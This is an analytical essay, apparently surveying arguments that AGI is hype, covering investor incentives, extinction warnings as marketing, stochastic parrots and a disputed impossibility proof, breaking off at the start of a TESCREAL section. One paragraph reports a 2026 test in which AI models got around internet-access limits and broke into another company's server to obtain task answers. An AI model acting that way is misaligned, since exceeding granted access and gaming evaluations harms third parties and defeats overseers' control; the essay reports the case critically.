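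Venture investors expect to lose money on many companies and make it back on the few that grow enormously. A vast, uncertain promise can therefore suit them better than a modest, safe one, and they encourage founders to exaggerate. Their money pays for real products such as ChatGPT. When those products succeed, the larger promise becomes easier to believe and investors put in more money. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, the largest by a private technology start-up at the time.

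The vague timing of AGI also helps those selling it. They can argue that it is close enough for investors to hurry and regulators to keep out of the way, but far enough off that they haven't yet failed to deliver it. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 or the end of the 2030s.

This is a plausible account of why people keep investing, but the same process would occur if the promise were true. Investors in a technology that was about to transform the economy would face the same uncertainties, tell similar stories about the future and be encouraged by early successes. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on a separate claim that there is no evidence such a transformation is achievable, which was easier to argue in 2025 than it is after the mathematics of 2026. Some of the promises also have dates. Demis Hassabis, the head of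 Google DeepMind, said in June 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030". People will be able to check this before long if he specifies what would count.

### The $100 billion definition

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to leaked documents that journalists described in December 2024. Critics have quoted this definition ever since. Belsunces Gonçalves takes it as a sign that the economic case for AGI depends more on financial speculation than on anything the technology has been shown to do.

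Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the two companies used the profit threshold to decide when the licence ran out. Without such a rule, OpenAI could have declared AGI early and kept its best models to itself. The threshold is absurd as a definition of intelligence, since Apple makes roughly that much profit in a year, mainly by selling phones, and a machine that cured cancer but made no money would not meet it. But the clause shows that Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, would not rely on the word "AGI" alone.

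In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. By the time of the Astra briefing, the AGI clause no longer had any force, so OpenAI could welcome everyone to the "AGI era" without having to prove anything to Microsoft.

### Who bears the risk

Bender reports that worldwide investment in AI came to $252.3 billion in 2024, and that AI companies took 64% of the money invested in American start-ups in the first half of 2025. Much of the more recent money is borrowed. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex,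 circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's chips, so that trouble at one company quickly spreads to the other.

Only part of this money is a bet on AGI, because AI companies already sell other products. But share prices depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expected, and the Bank thought that some prices still looked "stretched". Debt also changes the position that Belsunces Gonçalves describes. The promise of AGI may have no date, but borrowers must repay their bonds on schedule whether or not AGI has arrived.

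Workers bear some of the risk too. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, note that American employers cited AI as the reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026. They suspect that many managers acted on an unproven belief about productivity. They cite a study in which 56% of companies that announced cuts saw their share prices fall over the following months. That is weak evidence that AI couldn't do the work, since struggling companies are more likely both to cut jobs and to lose value.

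### Testing a system with no defined use

Gebru and Torres, whose main charge against AGI concerns eugenics, also object to it on engineering grounds. A bridge designer knows how much traffic and wind the bridge must bear and can test the design against those figures. A drug company tests a medicine for a particular illness at a particular dose. AGI is supposed to do more or less anything, so nobody can list the uses to test it for. Gebru and Torres call this an unscoped system and argue that nobody can show that such a system is safe.

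Bender adds that AI researchers have a poor record of measuring generality. They have treated a very large set of images, or a collection of different language tasks, as a test of general ability, and then claimed progress in "visual understanding" or "natural language understanding". She also cites a survey by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues of documented AI failures. Some systems were given impossible tasks, some were badly designed, and others broke down in ordinary use or under attack. Sellers' exaggerated claims about the systems made all of these failures more dangerous.

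One reply is that testers can take a sample, as a driving examiner does by watching a learner for half an hour on a few roads. Developers could draw requests at random from the ones people actually make and count the failures. If a system fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it gets through n random requests without failing is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 requests with no failures, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests.

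One failure in 1,000 is fine for restaurant recommendations, but a service that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail 100,000 times a day. By the same formula, testers would need three billion results without a disaster to show that one happens less than once in a billion requests, and someone or something would have to judge each result. Sampling also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but a general system is attractive because people keep finding new uses for it. Attackers also look for requests that fail rather than choosing them at random.

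An AI agent can do damage even while it is being tested. *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's models could break into computer systems, which OpenAI ran with the models' usual refusals reduced. The models worked out that a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, held the answers to their tasks. They got around the limits on their internet access and broke into the server. Seymour says the models didn't go rogue, because they were doing the kind of thing they had been set up to do, and he blames OpenAI for sloppy controls. He seems right about who was responsible, but OpenAI hadn't asked for an attack on another company, and its test plan hadn't allowed for one.

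These are serious problems for anyone who wants to rule out rare disasters, but they don't show that general systems are untestable. A laptop has no defined set of uses either, and we test it for the job at hand. A hospital that wants a language model to check prescriptions can test it on ones with known doses and errors. This works less well for someone alone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain, because nobody has tested the model for that person's case and no pharmacist will check the answer.

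### Dropping AGI as a goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Blili-Hamelin and a larger group, proposes that researchers give up AGI as the aim of their field. The paper describes six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI worsens all of them. For instance, researchers who say they are all working towards AGI may have quite different goals without noticing. Researchers can also adopt a goal because it is fashionable or well funded, whatever its merits. And people who want a system to do everything can keep putting off deciding what it is for.

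The group would prefer many specific goals, including scientific, practical and social ones. Specific goals have a good record. DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won its developers a Nobel Prize, had a clear task and measure of success. But in 2025, general language models, the kind people also use to write emails, achieved gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Work on generality has produced results that a list of specific goals might well have missed, even if "AGI" is a poor name for what the researchers were after.

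If the field does need a single goal, the group suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is a kinder aim than outperforming people at their jobs, but it is at least as vague as AGI, and a company could easily use it in advertising.

### Extinction warnings as marketing

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that his employers there and at OpenAI had been "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. The warnings caused alarm around the world and prompted several writers to argue that the industry was advertising itself.

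Seymour's essay first appeared in Jacobin as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). It borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". On this argument, a product that could end the human race must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors will pay for power. The warning also suggests that conscientious people should build it before careless people do. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle your work emails. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

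The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists barely questioned where claims about AI came from and assumed that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. He thinks the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate for years. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and argues that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators on it.

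These writers can make their case even if the warnings are sincere. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. This makes their claim more believable, but it also makes it a claim about the warnings' effects, for which they have little evidence. Seymour observes that apocalyptic talk hasn't hurt Anthropic's valuation, which he puts at $965 billion. But the valuation could have risen for other reasons, such as the number of programmers who pay to use Claude.

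Companies that sell dangerous products usually play the danger down. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes cause cancer. Arms makers advertise that their missiles kill people, but not that the missiles may endanger the buyer. Serazio's own research also suggests that companies advertise AI as a helpful assistant rather than a danger. The more than seventy television commercials he studied had themes such as efficiency and empowerment, and showed AI organising book clubs and helping to write eulogies. Talk of extinction might still appeal to investors, but that claim needs its own evidence.

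The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain warnings from people who had nothing to sell. Gubrud warned of an arms race in 1997, long before there was an AGI industry. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. He called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" when asked about it on the BBC's *Newsnight*. Ball can fairly reply that being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects, but that is a reason to doubt Hinton's judgment rather than his motives.

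The behavior of people in the industry is harder to interpret. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Slower development could reduce the value of any shares they hold, so their signatures are some evidence that they are worried. The evidence isn't strong, because signing a letter commits them to little and this one asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt.

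On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The publicity could easily be worth a delay that short. But Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. That is harder to explain as salesmanship, because the company can't sell the public a model it hasn't released.

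The evidence fits mixed motives better than a marketing plan. Many people at these companies seem afraid of what they are building, and they also know that fear makes their work look important. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, raises another possibility, that they are sincere but wrong. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. If he is right, both the warnings and the companies' promises of superintelligence are unfounded.

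### Whether the warnings hide present harm

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the charge of distraction most directly, arguing that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from existing systems of control, and the people who suffer under them, towards a distant catastrophe. One of its examples is the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on extreme risks and is now part of the AI Security Institute.

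AI already causes harms that talk of AGI can distract from. Bender describes how AI companies hide the people behind their products. By one estimate, about 80% of the work of making a machine-learning product goes into preparing data, which is often badly paid. Amazon's "just walk out" shops, which seemed to charge customers automatically, relied on workers in India. In *The AI Con* (2025), their book on AI hype, Bender and Hanna sum this up as "AI is always people". Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds that exaggerated claims have encouraged armies and health services to use AI before it is ready. But the claims that do this damage are about what AI can do today. A hospital that buys a bad diagnostic tool has usually believed a salesman's claims about that tool rather than a prediction of human extinction.

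People can hold both concerns at once. Eight days before it ran Seymour's essay, Jacobin published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats the risks of AI as existential and argues that managing them will require confronting the industry's concentrated power. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), also from the political left, tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

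### Protest against "AI"

Luccioni and LaCroix direct the charge of hype at the industry's opponents. Vandals in Montréal wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute. At protests elsewhere, people have carried pictures of killer robots and surveillance cameras, along with figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that attacking such different things as "AI" makes AI sound like a single creature with a will of its own. The companies like to present it this way, which draws attention away from the people who decided to build each system.

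They compare the alarm to a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's name for an outcry in which the press and the authorities exaggerate a minor threat and blame an unpopular group. In their view the panic about AI reverses this pattern, because the leading alarmists run the companies that make the technology, and the villain is an imaginary machine. They add that frightened governments may bring in licensing rules that only large companies can afford. Hanna and Bender, by contrast, think that the promise of AGI helps companies escape regulation. Both can happen, but critics should say which law they mean, or they can call it hype whether a company opposes regulation or asks for it.

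Luccioni and LaCroix's best example of how a vague word helps sellers is climate change. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the journalist Ezra Klein that the world would burn a lot more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, but that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful to climate science are generally small ones that make predictions from data. The new data centres are mainly for large language models, which use far more energy and have so far done little for the climate. Because both are called AI, Huang can use the good reputation of the small programs to excuse the large models' emissions.

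They are less convincing when they conclude that laws to govern "AI" are bound to fail because the word doesn't refer to a single kind of technology. Legal definitions do vary. South Korea's law refers to the imitation of human thinking, while the European Union's emphasises autonomy. But "vehicle" covers both bicycles and articulated lorries, and traffic law has different rules for each.

Protesters have also had more specific aims than their slogans suggest. If extinction warnings were meant to distract people from data centres, they haven't worked. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves report that San Francisco, the state of New York and Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction while they deal with public opposition and pressure on land and power.

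## The case that learning from text cannot yield general intelligence

People who call AGI a sales term can still accept that the technology might one day achieve it. Other critics argue that learning from text can't produce general intelligence, however much text and computing power a company buys. If they are right, every claim that a language model is approaching AGI is hype, and people can say so without waiting for test results.

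One argument that learning from text cannot yield general intelligence comes from linguistics and is based on the gap between words and the things they refer to. Another takes the form of a mathematical proof and comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

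The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A is satisfied. But when a bear attacks, A grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

The argument behind the story runs as follows:

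- Meaning is a relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to get across, which Bender and Koller call a communicative intent. In symbols, it is a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i an intent. To understand e is to work out i.
- Intents are about something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open.
- A language model, as Bender and Koller define it, learns only by predicting strings of text. It sees many examples of e and none of i.
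- The expressions alone don't contain enough information to work out the pairs.

Bender and Koller conclude that a language model can't learn meaning, whatever its size. This conclusion applies to AGI only if general intelligence requires meaning in this sense. They partly support that premise by saying that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. But their claim is narrower than its reputation suggests, since they also thought that large language models might become important components of a machine that does understand language.

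Most of the dispute is about the last step. Bender and Koller support it with evidence that children need other people to learn a language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. English-learning babies could tell certain Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after Mandarin television or radio. This is good evidence about children, but much weaker evidence about a learner that works quite differently and reads more text than a person could in thousands of lifetimes.

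Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. This assumes the octopus can only memorise. People learn addition without memorising every sum, and a learner that finds the rule can answer questions it has never seen.

Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference to their point. This is plausible if the point is about learning what words refer to. A person who speaks no Chinese can't learn what Chinese words refer to from a Chinese dictionary, and a second dictionary wouldn't help. But the amount of text seems to matter a great deal for giving practical advice. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears, though developers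 have trained it on more than text.

### Stochastic parrots

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a paper on the dangers of large language models. Its title gave critics the phrase "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Bender and her colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. They wrote that the text it produces is not based on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind.

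On this view, the reader supplies the meaning. Bender points to ELIZA, a chat program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It used simple rules to turn "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender argues that we make sense of language by asking what its author must have been trying to convey, and that we do this automatically, even when there is no author.

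Two of the four returned to the phrase in 2026, and they now disagree. In March, Mitchell published a post whose title denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay about what the phrase means, says that Mitchell had already moved some way from it in 2025. A paper she wrote with colleagues that year opposed autonomous AI agents on safety grounds and assumed that models could do far more than parrot. The essay says her 2026 post goes much further.

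Bender answered questions about the phrase in a post in May, and she still holds the view behind it. Her encyclopedia article says that today's chatbots are more complex than ELIZA, but that "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". So one co-author worries about what the systems can do, while Bender thinks people are still fooling themselves about it. OpenAI's Sam Altman took a different position in 2022, when he tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u".

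The disagreement is hard to settle because the phrase "stochastic parrot" covers several claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* counts seven, among them that models merely chain words together by frequency, that their apparent skill is brittle, that they can't revise their beliefs, and that they can't take responsibility for what they say. A critic who loses the argument over one can move to another without noticing. The essay concedes that the 2021 paper was mainly a warning about practical dangers and was not meant as precise philosophy.

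### More than text

Bender and Koller gave two further examples of what text leaves out. In one, a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub has to run a program and give the output. In the other, a model trained on large amounts of English text and photographs, with nothing to connect them, has to say how many of the dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admitted that both tests are "ridiculous". The models can't pass because their training data never showed what programs do or which words go with which pictures.

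Developers have since supplied both. They train models on images paired with text, and they have models write programs, run them and reward the ones that give the right result. Bender and Koller had already said that their argument didn't apply to systems with such extra data, and called the addition of photographs and other signals "an exciting avenue of research". They also granted that some code on GitHub contains unit tests, which specify what output a program should give for a certain input, and that a learner able to interpret these would have part of what it needed.

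The octopus argument therefore still stands as a claim about systems that learn from text alone, but the leading chatbots of 2026 do not learn from text alone. Anyone who uses the argument against them has to show that the extra training adds too little to change its conclusion.

The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) makes a related case against calling chatbots next-word predictors. It describes a test of the original version of GPT-2, which had only learned to continue text. Given the prompt "who was the president in 1880", the model continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", as if completing a history book. It didn't treat the words as a question, because on the internet the text that follows a question is often not an answer. Chatbots learn to answer questions through further training.

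GPT-2 is also tiny by present standards, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of size. A reader objected in the comments that every language model still predicts tokens and that later training only shifts the predictions. That is mechanically right, but after reinforcement learning the probabilities reflect what has earned rewards rather than estimate what some writer would have put next. The term "next-word predictor" describes the form of the output but gives little information about what the model had to learn to produce it.

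The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that extra sources of information change much. He agrees that a model is more useful if it can look up a timetable or live data to tell you whether a train has left. But the train's position reaches the model as more text, and the model responds to it as it does to any other prompt.

A passenger who reads the departures board also learns about the train from text. The board is informative because it changes when the train leaves, and a model with access to the board changes its answers too. Its answers depend on the state of the world, though it may not know what it is like to stand on a platform.

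Salvaggio himself finds the claim about readers the hardest part of the 2021 passage to accept, because an industry now adjusts chatbots' replies to suit an imagined reader. He has also moved away from describing AI agents as parrots. He calls them "stochastic flocks", and says in *on flocks* that a diagram of how Anthropic's programming agents work vindicated the phrase.

### What the models contain

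The simplest version of the parrot claim is that a model only records which words tend to follow which. This was a fair description of older programs, which counted, for example, how often "mat" came after "sat on the". Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain, because the next step depends only on the current state. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* replies that modern models aren't Markov chains.

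A model that can read only a fixed length of text is technically a Markov chain, if we count all the text it can currently read as its state. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and room for 1,000 of them, there are about 10^4699 possible states. No training text could cover more than a tiny fraction of these, and no computer could store a table of them. A model that gives sensible continuations must be using something more compact than a record of what followed each state.

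Researchers can look for this by probing, which means training a second, simple program to read some fact from the numbers inside a model. Kenneth Li and colleagues did so in 2022 with Othello, a board game in which players place and flip black and white discs. They trained a small model only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The second program could read from the model's internal numbers, with few errors, whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc. When the researchers altered those numbers to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

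The Othello experiment refutes the general claim that a system can't learn anything about a situation from strings of symbols that describe it. But language describes the world much less completely than a list of moves describes an Othello game, and the model presumably did not represent the discs as physical objects. The evidence for large models is less clear. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* says only that some of them seem to develop "partly coherent" representations of the subjects they reason about.

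Bender and Koller knew that researchers probing models had begun to find grammatical structure and similarities of meaning inside them, but they considered this a useful but weak reflection of meaning. They put more weight on experiments with BERT, a Google language model of the time. BERT did surprisingly well on a test about arguments until two researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated. Its score then fell to chance, because it had been relying on which words tended to appear in correct answers.

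That result supports the claim that models' skills are brittle, and it was a good reason for scepticism in 2020. But the claim is empirical and has to be tested against newer models. Since then, models have helped prove theorems that had no existing proof to copy. Brittleness is still worth testing for, but it no longer seems to describe language models in general.

The claim that a model can't revise its beliefs has a similar history. Developers normally stop changing a model's internal numbers after training, so critics said it couldn't learn anything new. But if you define an invented word in your message, a model can use it correctly for the rest of the conversation. It may not retain the word after the conversation ends. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and his co-authors, so the limitation remained in 2025, though engineers may eventually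 be able to remove it.

In 2020 some programs were learning to translate without ever seeing a sentence matched with its translation. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested inferring instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

Someone could say the same of any task, including proving the Riemann hypothesis. No test result could then refute the claim about meaning, but the claim would no longer imply any limit on what a machine can do, so it would give no reason to think AGI is impossible.

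None of these replies refutes the claim about responsibility. A person who makes a promise or gives advice can be held responsible for it, and some philosophers think this accountability is part of asserting or reasoning about anything. Salvaggio similarly defines a stochastic parrot as a system that produces fluent text "with no informed intention" and without accountability. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls this version "caged" because engineering can't refute it. But it concerns a system's social standing, not its abilities, so a machine could do most people's jobs and still be a parrot in this sense. The claim still matters to a patient who has followed a chatbot's bad advice and wants to know who is to blame.

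### A proof of impossibility

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) draw a stronger conclusion in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. The proof covers learning from every kind of human behaviour, not only text. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they aren't arguing that machines lack some special ingredient.

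They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She has perfect data about what people do in different situations, as much of it as she has time to collect, and any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

- D is a distribution over pairs (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia can draw examples from D.
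- n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation.
- K is the greatest length her finished program may have.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s.

She has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the chance that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction is the chance that a random choice would. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, the fraction is 1%. The extra amount ε(n) can be very small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. If it were 1/n², for instance, a success rate of 1.0001% would be enough for situations of 1,000 bits. Each time she tries, Dr Ingenia needs only a reasonable probability of success, δ(n), which may also be small.

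Van Rooij and her co-authors argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with n that no computer could finish in practice. They show this by reduction, a standard way of proving that one problem is at least as hard as another.

The other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw examples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. You know that either some fast program of at most a given length always predicts y from x, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which puts it among the problems that experts generally believe have no fast solution.

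Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour that goes with it. She would run her method several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one. That program should beat a coin toss if a perfect program exists, and will not if none exists. She would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so she can't have such a method.

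If the proof applies to the real world, any AI that a company finishes within years must fail even Dr Ingenia's very low standard. More data and larger models wouldn't help, because the difficulty grows faster than they can. Building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help either, since a quick way of making the pieces and putting them together would be a quick way of making the whole. Van Rooij and her colleagues call present systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will always expose them.

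### Which distribution?

Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D changes meaning during the proof. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task, but in the reduction it can be any distribution from which a reasonably fast program can draw examples. The proof therefore requires a method that works for all such distributions, although Dr Ingenia's method only has to work for human behaviour.

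To show the problem, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" with the recognition of pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to recognise these pictures, yet neural networks have recognised them well since 2012. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones, a trivial task.

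A problem can be impossible to solve in general but easy in a particular case. Suppose a row of 128 switches controls a lamp, and you have to learn the rule by watching what the lamp does at random settings. If the lamp is on exactly when one particular switch is on, each setting rules out about half of the remaining wrong switches. After 20 settings, the chance that any wrong switch still fits what you have seen is about 1 in 8,000.

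Now suppose a short encryption program with a secret key controls the lamp. If the encryption is good, the lamp seems to behave at random, and you would have to search through about 2^128 keys to find the rule. No fast method can learn every lamp that a short program might control, so learning about lamps is intractable in general. But we can't infer from this how hard it is to learn about a particular lamp.

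Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and English speakers mostly put their words in a recognisable order. A method that starts with suitable assumptions can exploit such structure, as image-recognition networks do with a design that suits natural pictures. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and her colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour is too irregular for this to work. He doesn't claim to have shown that all of it is regular enough, and nobody else has shown that either.

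They might reply that some human behaviour is like the encrypted lamp. People can encrypt messages with a pen, paper and a secret key, and no program could learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy considers this case and doesn't find it interesting. One reason to agree with him is that another person couldn't predict the result either. An artificial mind doesn't have to break codes to be as intelligent as a human being, though it should be able to encrypt a message.

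Van Rooij and her co-authors don't seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. She had already stressed on social media that the proof allows only distributions from which a fast program can draw examples, not arbitrary ones. He answers that this excludes very little, because such a program could easily produce nonsense that no human would write.

His objection also undermines their claim to have found a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They made Dr Ingenia's job easier in several ways, such as giving her perfect data and a very low pass mark. But they also required her method to work on distributions that have nothing to do with people, which may have made the job much harder.

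Experience supports Guerzhoy. Answering a message is a human behaviour, and nearly every string of letters of a suitable length is gibberish, so choosing a reply at random would almost never succeed. Chatbots regularly write replies that a person might have written. Van Rooij and her colleagues say that this likeness disappears under rigorous testing. Models do often behave oddly in such tests, which shows that they are imperfect but not that they do no better than chance.

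Children are also a problem for the proof, because they learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, from limited and messy data. The natural explanation is that evolution has given them brains suited to the task. But that would mean a learner with the right starting point can succeed, and the proof was supposed to cover every possible learning method.

Guerzhoy is not the only critic. *10 quick takes about AGI* says that complexity theory is of no practical use for finding the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern deterministic methods that must work in every case. That isn't quite fair to van Rooij and her colleagues, whose proof allows Dr Ingenia to use chance and to fail often, though the point about "every case" does apply. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts many such arguments by the kind of limit they are meant to show.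 It concludes that even those that can be stated formally are far from proof, usually because cognitive science isn't advanced enough or because a worst-case result doesn't settle what happens in typical cases.

### "Makeism"

Van Rooij and her colleagues are cognitive scientists first, and much of their paper is about how AI affects the study of the mind. They think a set of beliefs they call "makeism" has misled their field. Makeists believe that we can recreate human cognition in a computer, and that if we did so we could explain it. Some also believe that we can't explain it in any other way.

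The attitude dates back at least to 1957, when Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced that "machines that think, that learn and create" already existed and would soon be able to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Van Rooij and her co-authors want to keep the idea that thinking is computation, because it helps psychologists state theories precisely and reject those whose computations would take a brain too long. Bender, who adopts their term, is less sure of the idea. She notes that earlier thinkers compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery or a piano, depending on the technology of their day.

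Their rejection of the first makeist belief depends on the proof, so Guerzhoy's objection leaves it without much support. Their doubts about the second belief don't depend on the proof. Two programs can sort a list by different methods, and you can't tell from the sorted list which method produced it. Similarly, an AI could behave exactly like a person yet work quite differently inside. Radboud University, where van Rooij and Guest work, quotes a comparison with tide tables, which people used to predict high water long before they understood what caused the tides.

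Building something is not enough to understand it. For example, developers still can't explain much of what their language models do. This is a serious problem for psychologists who want to use chatbots in place of human volunteers, but much less of one for a company that wants to build AGI, because a machine can do people's work even if it doesn't help us understand how people do it.

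## The case that the AGI project descends from eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the desire for AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements that, in their view, drive the race to build AGI.

Gebru says that Google fired her for raising concerns about large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR. According to TIME, DAIR has focused on the poorly paid workers behind AI products and the beliefs of the people trying to build AGI.

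Torres, a philosopher and historian, used to belong to the movement the paper criticises. Torres told R.U. Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* that their second published paper criticised transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits. Torres later came to accept that view and spent years among longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

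In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 public conversation with Gebru, Torres gave three reasons for leaving the longtermist movement. Torres had begun to read scholars who weren't white men, and had found the philosophical arguments for longtermism weaker than expected. Torres also worried about the history of utopian movements that turned violent, because people who expect paradise can excuse almost anything that brings it closer. A former member knows the movement's people and writings unusually well, but may also judge it more harshly than an outsider would.

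Gebru originally asked Torres to help her write about eugenic thinking in the AGI movement. They kept getting stuck because, each time they named someone, they had to explain which of several movements that person belonged to. Torres suggested the acronym TESCREAL to save space. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen later added "TESCREAList" to his Twitter profile.

Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, says they drew on the writings of leading figures in the movement, investigative journalism about its projects and money, and historians' work on eugenics and transhumanism. Such sources can show what people said and whom they knew and paid. They are less useful for showing why a company did what it did, unless someone there wrote down the reasons.

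### The seven movements

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which is based on the paper, gives founders and dates for the seven:

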